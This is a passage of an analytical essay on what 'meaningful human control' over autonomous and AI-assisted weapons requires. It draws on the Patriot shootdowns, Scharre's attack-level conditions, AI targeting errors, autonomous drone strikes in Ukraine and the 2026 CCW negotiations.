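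Commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before a launch. On 2 April a Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired as soon as a launcher was ready. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, thinks the interceptor searched for the ballistic missile, found nothing and homed on a nearby US Navy F-18. The pilot died.

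Both shootdowns fail the primer's standard, even though a human was present each time. In the first, the operator made a conscious decision to fire, but had bad information and training that discouraged doubt. In the second, the officer did not knowingly decide to fire. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, wrote that the official requirement for "positive human control" often meant little more than "a warm body" at the control station. He concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

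The primer cites the shootdowns as a real example of the accountability gap. Hawley's account suggests that the opposite can also happen, with a human in the loop taking the blame for faults in design and training. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer in the F-18 case for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

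Hawley also raises a problem for the training component. A general described the work to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, and Hawley was no longer sure what adequate training for that job would be. An army might therefore be unable to meet the CNAS standard for some supervised weapons.

### How one fault can cause many strikes

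The two shootdowns made up 18 percent of Patriot's 11 engagements in that war. But Patriot rarely failed relative to its opportunities for error. Sixty batteries were in the field while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, giving the system millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy. Scharre drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that rare failures become inevitable in complex systems whose parts react quickly to one another. Supervisors may not understand such a failure in time to stop it. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open.

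In this 2016 paper, Scharre asked what makes human control effective rather than what makes it meaningful. Operators must be able to predict what a system will do, including when it will fail, and correct it when it does. He judged the danger by "damage potential", the harm a system could do from when it goes wrong until a human stops it.

Scharre compared what four weapons could do if their seekers mistook friendly radars for enemy ones. A HARM has only minutes to find a wrong target, and its crew can stop firing more. A Harpy has hours, though it can destroy only one radar, and the crew may be unable to recall others already in the air. If a reusable drone needs permission for each strike, its controller can refuse. Without that safeguard, the same drone could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles. In a hypothetical fleet of fifty such drones with four missiles each, a single software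 fault could cause 200 wrong strikes.

People make mistakes too, but thousands of them rarely make the same one at the same time. Scharre thought this variety protects an army against mass failure. It protects less well when everyone relies on the same machine, as the Patriot crews did. Scharre's best example of a human fail-safe is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 dismissed a computer's warning of five American missiles. Petrov knew, independently of the computer, that a real first strike with only five missiles made no sense.

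### Can a standard based on current practice criticise it?

An obvious objection to the primer's method is that accepted practice may be bad. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, attributed about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. CNA proposed judging weapons policy by how well it prevents such mistakes and focusing less on the human's place in the process.

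Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, written for ICRAC in 2019, started from ethical and legal principles instead. They held that human control must act as a fail-safe, make it possible to hold someone responsible, and ensure that a moral agent takes decisions about people's lives. By default, a human should choose the targets, perhaps from a program's suggestions. States could negotiate exceptions, such as letting ship defences fire under a supervisor who can veto an attack. A weapon that picks and attacks targets with no further human involvement would never qualify for an exception.

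Amoroso and Tamburrini cited the primer in agreeing with Horowitz and Scharre that one strict rule for every weapon would go too far. The approaches differ over the Harpy, a weapon already in service that fails Amoroso and Tamburrini's test. Horowitz and Scharre's result depends partly on which weapons they chose to examine. Their examples include missiles, bombs and ship defences but not the Harpy. Had they included it, they would have had to call its use meaningful control or explain why an existing weapon fell short.

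In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 paper for Article 36, Roff and Moyes asked for predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information, accountability and a "potential for timely intervention". An opaque weapon would fail their test no matter how long armies had used it. They also wanted safeguards before, during and after an attack.

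Crootof doubted that better wording would end the argument, because states that accepted the CNAS components would start to dispute what "informed", "sufficient" and "properly trained" mean. She thought some vagueness was useful, since states often agree on a broad principle first and settle its content later, as they have with the rule against indiscriminate weapons. But she thought no interpretation should weaken the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

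The primer partly answers the objection. Horowitz and Scharre wrote that if control of the required kind has never existed in war, the definition "sheds little light" on what autonomy changes. They called their criteria "merely a starting point" in Just Security's *Defining "Meaningful Human Control" Over Autonomous Weapons*. The components also require more than following existing habits, since operators must know enough to ensure that an attack is lawful. A common practice can fail that test, and the Patriot crews' reliance on their computers arguably did. The standard gives much weaker grounds for rejecting a practice that is lawful, well tested and well understood but still morally wrong, which is how many campaigners see machines that kill people.

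### Evidence from AI-assisted targeting

Armed forces now use AI to suggest targets that people then approve, so the quality of human decisions matters even where no autonomous weapon is involved. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes several worrying cases. In one, the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that early in the Gaza war, Israeli personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas targets, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. If that report is right, those personnel were in nearly the same position as the person with the light bulb in the primer.

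On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, US forces struck 1,000 targets with the help of Maven, a command-and-control system made by Palantir. One strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Outdated data was the likely cause, but Maven's exact role is still unclear. The day's strikes averaged one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams can work at once and planners may have chosen targets in advance. But someone who approves a strike based on an old record can act deliberately and still lack the information the primer requires. Palantir has since changed Maven to recheck its underlying intelligence before it makes recommendations.

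In September 2026 CNN reported that US forces had been preparing to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when the error was discovered. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of where the data came from. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing that month warned that AI also shortens the time people have to intervene.

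These cases became public because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often operators catch a machine's mistakes. Armed forces could find out by recording what evidence operators see, how long they spend on each recommendation and how often they reject one.

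## Whether a human must approve each target

The 2015 primer left open whether humans must control the rules of engagement, each attack or each shot. Article 36 had asked for control over individual attacks and accepted that one attack might include several targets. In *Army of None*, Scharre argued that the law of war also requires human control over at least each attack.

### From human duties to a single approval

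Scharre published a short version of the argument, *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war*, in April 2018 on a blog run by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions. He thought that any rule based on current technology would soon be out of date, so he proposed starting from the human instead and asking which decisions people should keep "not because machines cannot make them, but because they shouldn't".

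He based his answer on the law. The ICRC and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual agree that the rules on attacks bind people and that a weapon cannot have legal duties. So whoever launches a weapon, or orders its launch, must judge whether the attack is lawful and cannot leave that judgement to the weapon. That person can still delegate particular tasks. The manual treats selecting and engaging a target as a "factual determination" that a weapon might be able to make.

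The treaty defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Scharre took the plural "acts" to mean that one attack can contain many engagements, and concluded that "a human would not need to approve every single target". On his reading, an autonomous weapon could lawfully search for targets, choose among them and strike, as long as a human had approved the attack and the weapon's use met the other rules. But a 1987 ICRC commentary describes an attack as an operation "limited in time and place", and Scharre wrote that it would make no sense to treat months of fighting as one attack.

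He drew three conditions from this:

- A human judges whether the attack is lawful.
- That person has enough information about the targets, the weapon, the environment and the context to judge this particular attack.
- The weapon's autonomy has limits in space, time, possible targets and means of attack.

The first two conditions resemble the primer's requirements for informed decisions. The third stops a commander from approving an attack so broad that the approval means nothing.

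The argument relies heavily on the plural "acts". An infantry assault on a village is also one attack with many acts of violence, yet the colonel who orders it does not decide who gets shot. Each soldier still has to tell fighters from civilians. The plural shows that an attack can contain many engagements, but not that one judgement at the start is enough for all of them. To show that, Scharre also needs the manual's premise that a machine can take over the soldier's part because that part is a matter of establishing facts. This is plausible when the target is a radar with a distinctive signal, but much less so when it is a man who may be raising his hands to surrender.

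### Two hours or three weeks

In an invented case that shows how the conditions work, a commander wants to clear a route for aircraft across a 20-by-20-kilometre square of enemy territory. Overnight, intelligence officers have picked up signals from four air-defence radars there. They have also checked that the area has no airport and that no civilian radar nearby gives off a similar signal. The radars move, so nobody knows exactly where they will be. The commander approves using eight radar-hunting munitions for two hours.

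This attack probably meets all three conditions. A person has judged it lawful, using information that is a few hours old and covers the right area. The munitions can strike only one class of target, within an area of 400 square kilometres, and no more than eight times in total. If a fifth enemy radar switches on, a munition may destroy it even though nobody knew it was there.

Now suppose the same approval lasts three weeks instead of two hours, and an automatic launcher sends up new munitions as the old ones run out of fuel. The area and the target class are the same, and the approval still has a time limit. But the commander's information about the area dates from the first morning. By the tenth day, an aid agency may have brought in a radar to guide relief flights, or families may have moved in next to an enemy radar. The time limit fails because it outlasts the information behind the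 approval, and so the information condition fails too. Scharre anticipated this when he wrote that a judgement of lawfulness might lapse as time passed or circumstances changed.

He did not say when the approval would lapse, and left the limits "open for debate". No single time limit would work everywhere, since twelve hours might be acceptable over empty desert and thirty minutes could be too long over a city. The commander could renew the approval every two hours, which would take 252 approvals over the three weeks. Each renewal would be only as good as the new intelligence behind it, and an officer who renewed without checking that intelligence would be little better than the person in the primer who presses a button when a bulb lights up.

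Long attacks also distort judgments of proportionality. If a commander weighs three weeks of expected civilian harm against three weeks of military advantage, a large overall gain could hide individual strikes that would be unjustifiable on their own. Approving smaller attacks separately makes such strikes harder to overlook.

Scharre's later comments suggest that he still wants limits on autonomy but expects them to come under pressure. In 2023 he interpreted the Pentagon's revised directive as ruling out autonomous weapons unbounded in time and geography, which matches his third condition. CNAS describes a more recent interview in which he explains why "we are hurtling toward a 'battlefield singularity'", meaning a point at which machines fight too fast for people to keep up. Armies near that point would have a strong reason to approve bigger and longer attacks, because returning to a human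 for each new decision would slow them down.

### The case for judging every use of lethal force

Peter Asaro, who came up with the light bulb example the primer borrowed, does not think it is enough for a human to approve an attack as a whole. In a 2012 article for the *International Review of the Red Cross*, he argued that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined that the force is legitimate in that case. He compared this with the courts, where a human has to weigh the evidence and decide whether the rule fits the case. On this view, a commander who approves a class of targets has chosen a rule, but nobody has judged whether to apply it to the person the weapon is about to kill.

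Asaro's position has some support in law. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that the duty to verify targets still applies when a drone finds its target after losing contact with its pilot. Scharre could reply that a sensor may verify the target, provided a person has good reason to trust it in those conditions. The rule does not specify who or what must look at the target, so lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether it implicitly requires a person to.

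Asaro's position would rule out the two-hour attack on the radars, assuming they have crews, and more people could die if the alternative is to bomb every place where a radar might be hidden. His argument is much stronger for weapons that target people. A radar remains a military object until someone captures or abandons it, but a soldier can surrender or collapse from a wound within seconds. The law protects him from that moment, and a person who judged him a lawful target an hour earlier could not have known this would happen.

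### The girl with the radio

Scharre's best case for human judgement, in *Army of None*, involves a person rather than a radar as the potential target. He was with a sniper team on a ridge near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan when a girl of about five or six came up the slope with some goats. She walked around the soldiers, staring at them, and they realised that she had a radio and was reporting their position to the Taliban. Fighters arrived soon after she left.

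Nobody on the team suggested shooting her, and the soldiers knew without consulting a rule that it would be wrong. Yet Scharre believed the law would have allowed it, because the law sets no minimum age for a combatant and she was taking part in the fighting by scouting. He wrote that a robot that followed the law perfectly would have killed her.

This story is awkward for the attack-level argument. Suppose a commander had approved an attack on "enemy scouts" within two kilometres of the ridge for the next hour, after judging it lawful, getting good information about the area and setting tight limits. The attack would have met all three conditions, and the weapon would still have killed the girl.

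A careful commander could exclude children from the target class, if the weapon's sensors could recognise them, and leave out anything else doubtful before launch. But this restraint covers only cases that someone has thought of in advance, and the soldiers on the ridge had not expected a small girl with goats. This limit matters less when the targets are radars, because there are fewer surprises and little reason for mercy, although there might be reason to spare the crew.

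Scharre's conditions describe the least that the law requires, and the story is about what morality adds, so the two are consistent. But the blog post opens with the question of which decisions machines shouldn't make, and its answer describes existing law. Someone moved by the story could accept his whole legal argument and still want a human to approve each strike on a person.

### The rules Scharre considered

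Near the end of *Army of None*, Scharre weighs four kinds of international rule. The most ambitious is a ban on fully autonomous weapons. He doubts it would hold, because the difference between a weapon that needs human permission to attack and one that doesn't may be a few lines of software, which a rival cannot inspect. States that feared their rivals were cheating would want such weapons themselves.

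A narrower ban would cover only autonomous weapons that target people. Scharre thought this more practical, since armies need machine speed less against people than against missiles. It would also fit the moral argument better, because it would protect the girl on the ridge while still allowing ship defences and radar-hunting munitions. Human Rights Watch still wants such a ban.

His third option was a set of "rules of the road" to keep autonomous systems from starting or escalating a fight by accident. The last, which he developed for the ICRC, was a general principle about human judgement in war. He admitted that it would not tell states which weapons they may have. He compared it to proportionality, which sets no figure for acceptable civilian deaths but still gives people a standard to argue from. The comparison is fair, but it also shows the proposal's weakness, because armies that accept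 proportionality regularly disagree about whether a strike met it.

### Autonomous strikes in Ukraine

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts think the drones were fully autonomous. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and the group of about six that included the drone that killed the three people sent no radio signals. In the wreckage, investigators found small Nvidia computers, terrain images for navigation, and code that showed what the drones had been trained to recognise. The experts believe an operator sets a course for a site such as a petrol station, and the drone then chooses a target there, such as a propane tank.

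This evidence comes from one side in the war, although reporters saw and photographed two of the drones. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also describes operators directing the drone towards a specific place.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz sees the strike as proof that existing law is inadequate. He writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", so it is hard to say who intended the deaths. But ordinary bombs also kill bystanders whom nobody selected. And if Meduza's account is right, the operators chose the petrol station as well as the target category.

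Judged by Scharre's conditions, the attack was narrowly limited to one site, one short flight and one kind of object, but it had problems with the other two conditions. A petrol station is a civilian object unless it serves a military purpose, and neither Meduza nor Castellanos-Jankiewicz mentions a military purpose. The operators also could not see who was there when the drone arrived. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.

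Requiring a human to approve each target might have changed little. An operator who picked a specific tank from a photograph the day before would have sent the same drone to the same place, and it could have hit the same building. Used that way, the drone might even count as semi-autonomous under the CNAS definitions. A live video link and a way to abort would have been more useful to an operator who cared about civilians. So the strike is a better argument for giving operators current information and the ability to call off an attack than for requiring them to choose each target.

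The earlier Ukrainian attack near Bakhmut, in which drones killed at least two soldiers, is a harder test of Scharre's argument. According to the drones' maker, the people who launch them "know everything will be dead" in the area they have picked. This attack was also confined to a set area, and its targets seem to have been soldiers. But if the maker's description is accurate, the drones would also have killed anyone there who was wounded or trying to surrender. A commander could lawfully approve such an attack only with good reason to believe that nobody protected by law would be in the area, or that the drones could recognise and spare them.

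More cases are likely. Ukraine says Russia has tested autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets on their own. Meduza reports that, until recently, both sides used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets an operator had already chosen.

### The UN text of September 2026

While these tests went on, the CCW's expert group was finishing three years of work on possible rules. By then its drafts had moved away from the word "meaningful". The group's *Rolling Text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is closer to the Pentagon's phrase than to Article 36's.

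The draft before delegates at the start of September 2026 had much in common with Scharre's conditions. Bonnie Docherty summarized its main points in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group. The draft put weapons under a responsible chain of command and included limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements. Only a human could change a weapon's targets or mission, and there had to be a way to deactivate it. A cap on engagements would limit the damage from the three-week attack even if the commander's information was out of date.

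Delegates were close to agreement by 3 September. In the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Switzerland calls the latest draft the minimum basis for moving forward and warns against further deletions. The United States and Russia then spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the final day, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a *Washington Post* report based on documents and people familiar with the closed talks. Among other things, they removed requirements that humans review AI-identified military targets before an attack and that weapons be predictable and reliable.

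The first deletion does not affect Scharre's argument, because he never claimed that the law requires a human to review each target. The second removes something his argument depends on, because a commander cannot judge an attack lawful without a good idea of what the weapon will do. In August the ICRC (2026) had argued that the draft's requirement of predictability, together with its ban on weapons whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit, implemented the existing rule against indiscriminate attacks.

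The group adopted the shortened text by consensus on 4 September. Under that text, human judgement and control are still necessary to comply with the law. The group's chair told a preparatory meeting that people must also be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This keeps part of what the word "predictable" was meant to ensure.

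States that accepted the text do not agree on what it demands. Russia told the same meeting that each state should decide what form human control takes. Türkiye said, in another United Nations transcript, that the text does not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Both statements are compatible with Scharre's view that a human can approve an attack and leave the weapon to find the targets. But Russia's position would also let a state decide that a three-week approval was enough.

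### The November review conference

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide whether to turn the text into a treaty. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed a proposal early in the week to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. He favours a treaty, and his account of the closed sessions relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors.

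The CCW works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. The proposed protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, delegates were considering a draft to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and omitted the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

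The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but have not settled its content or legal status. Any member, including Russia and the United States, can still block a binding protocol within the CCW, and Løvold concludes that states wanting one will have to negotiate it elsewhere.
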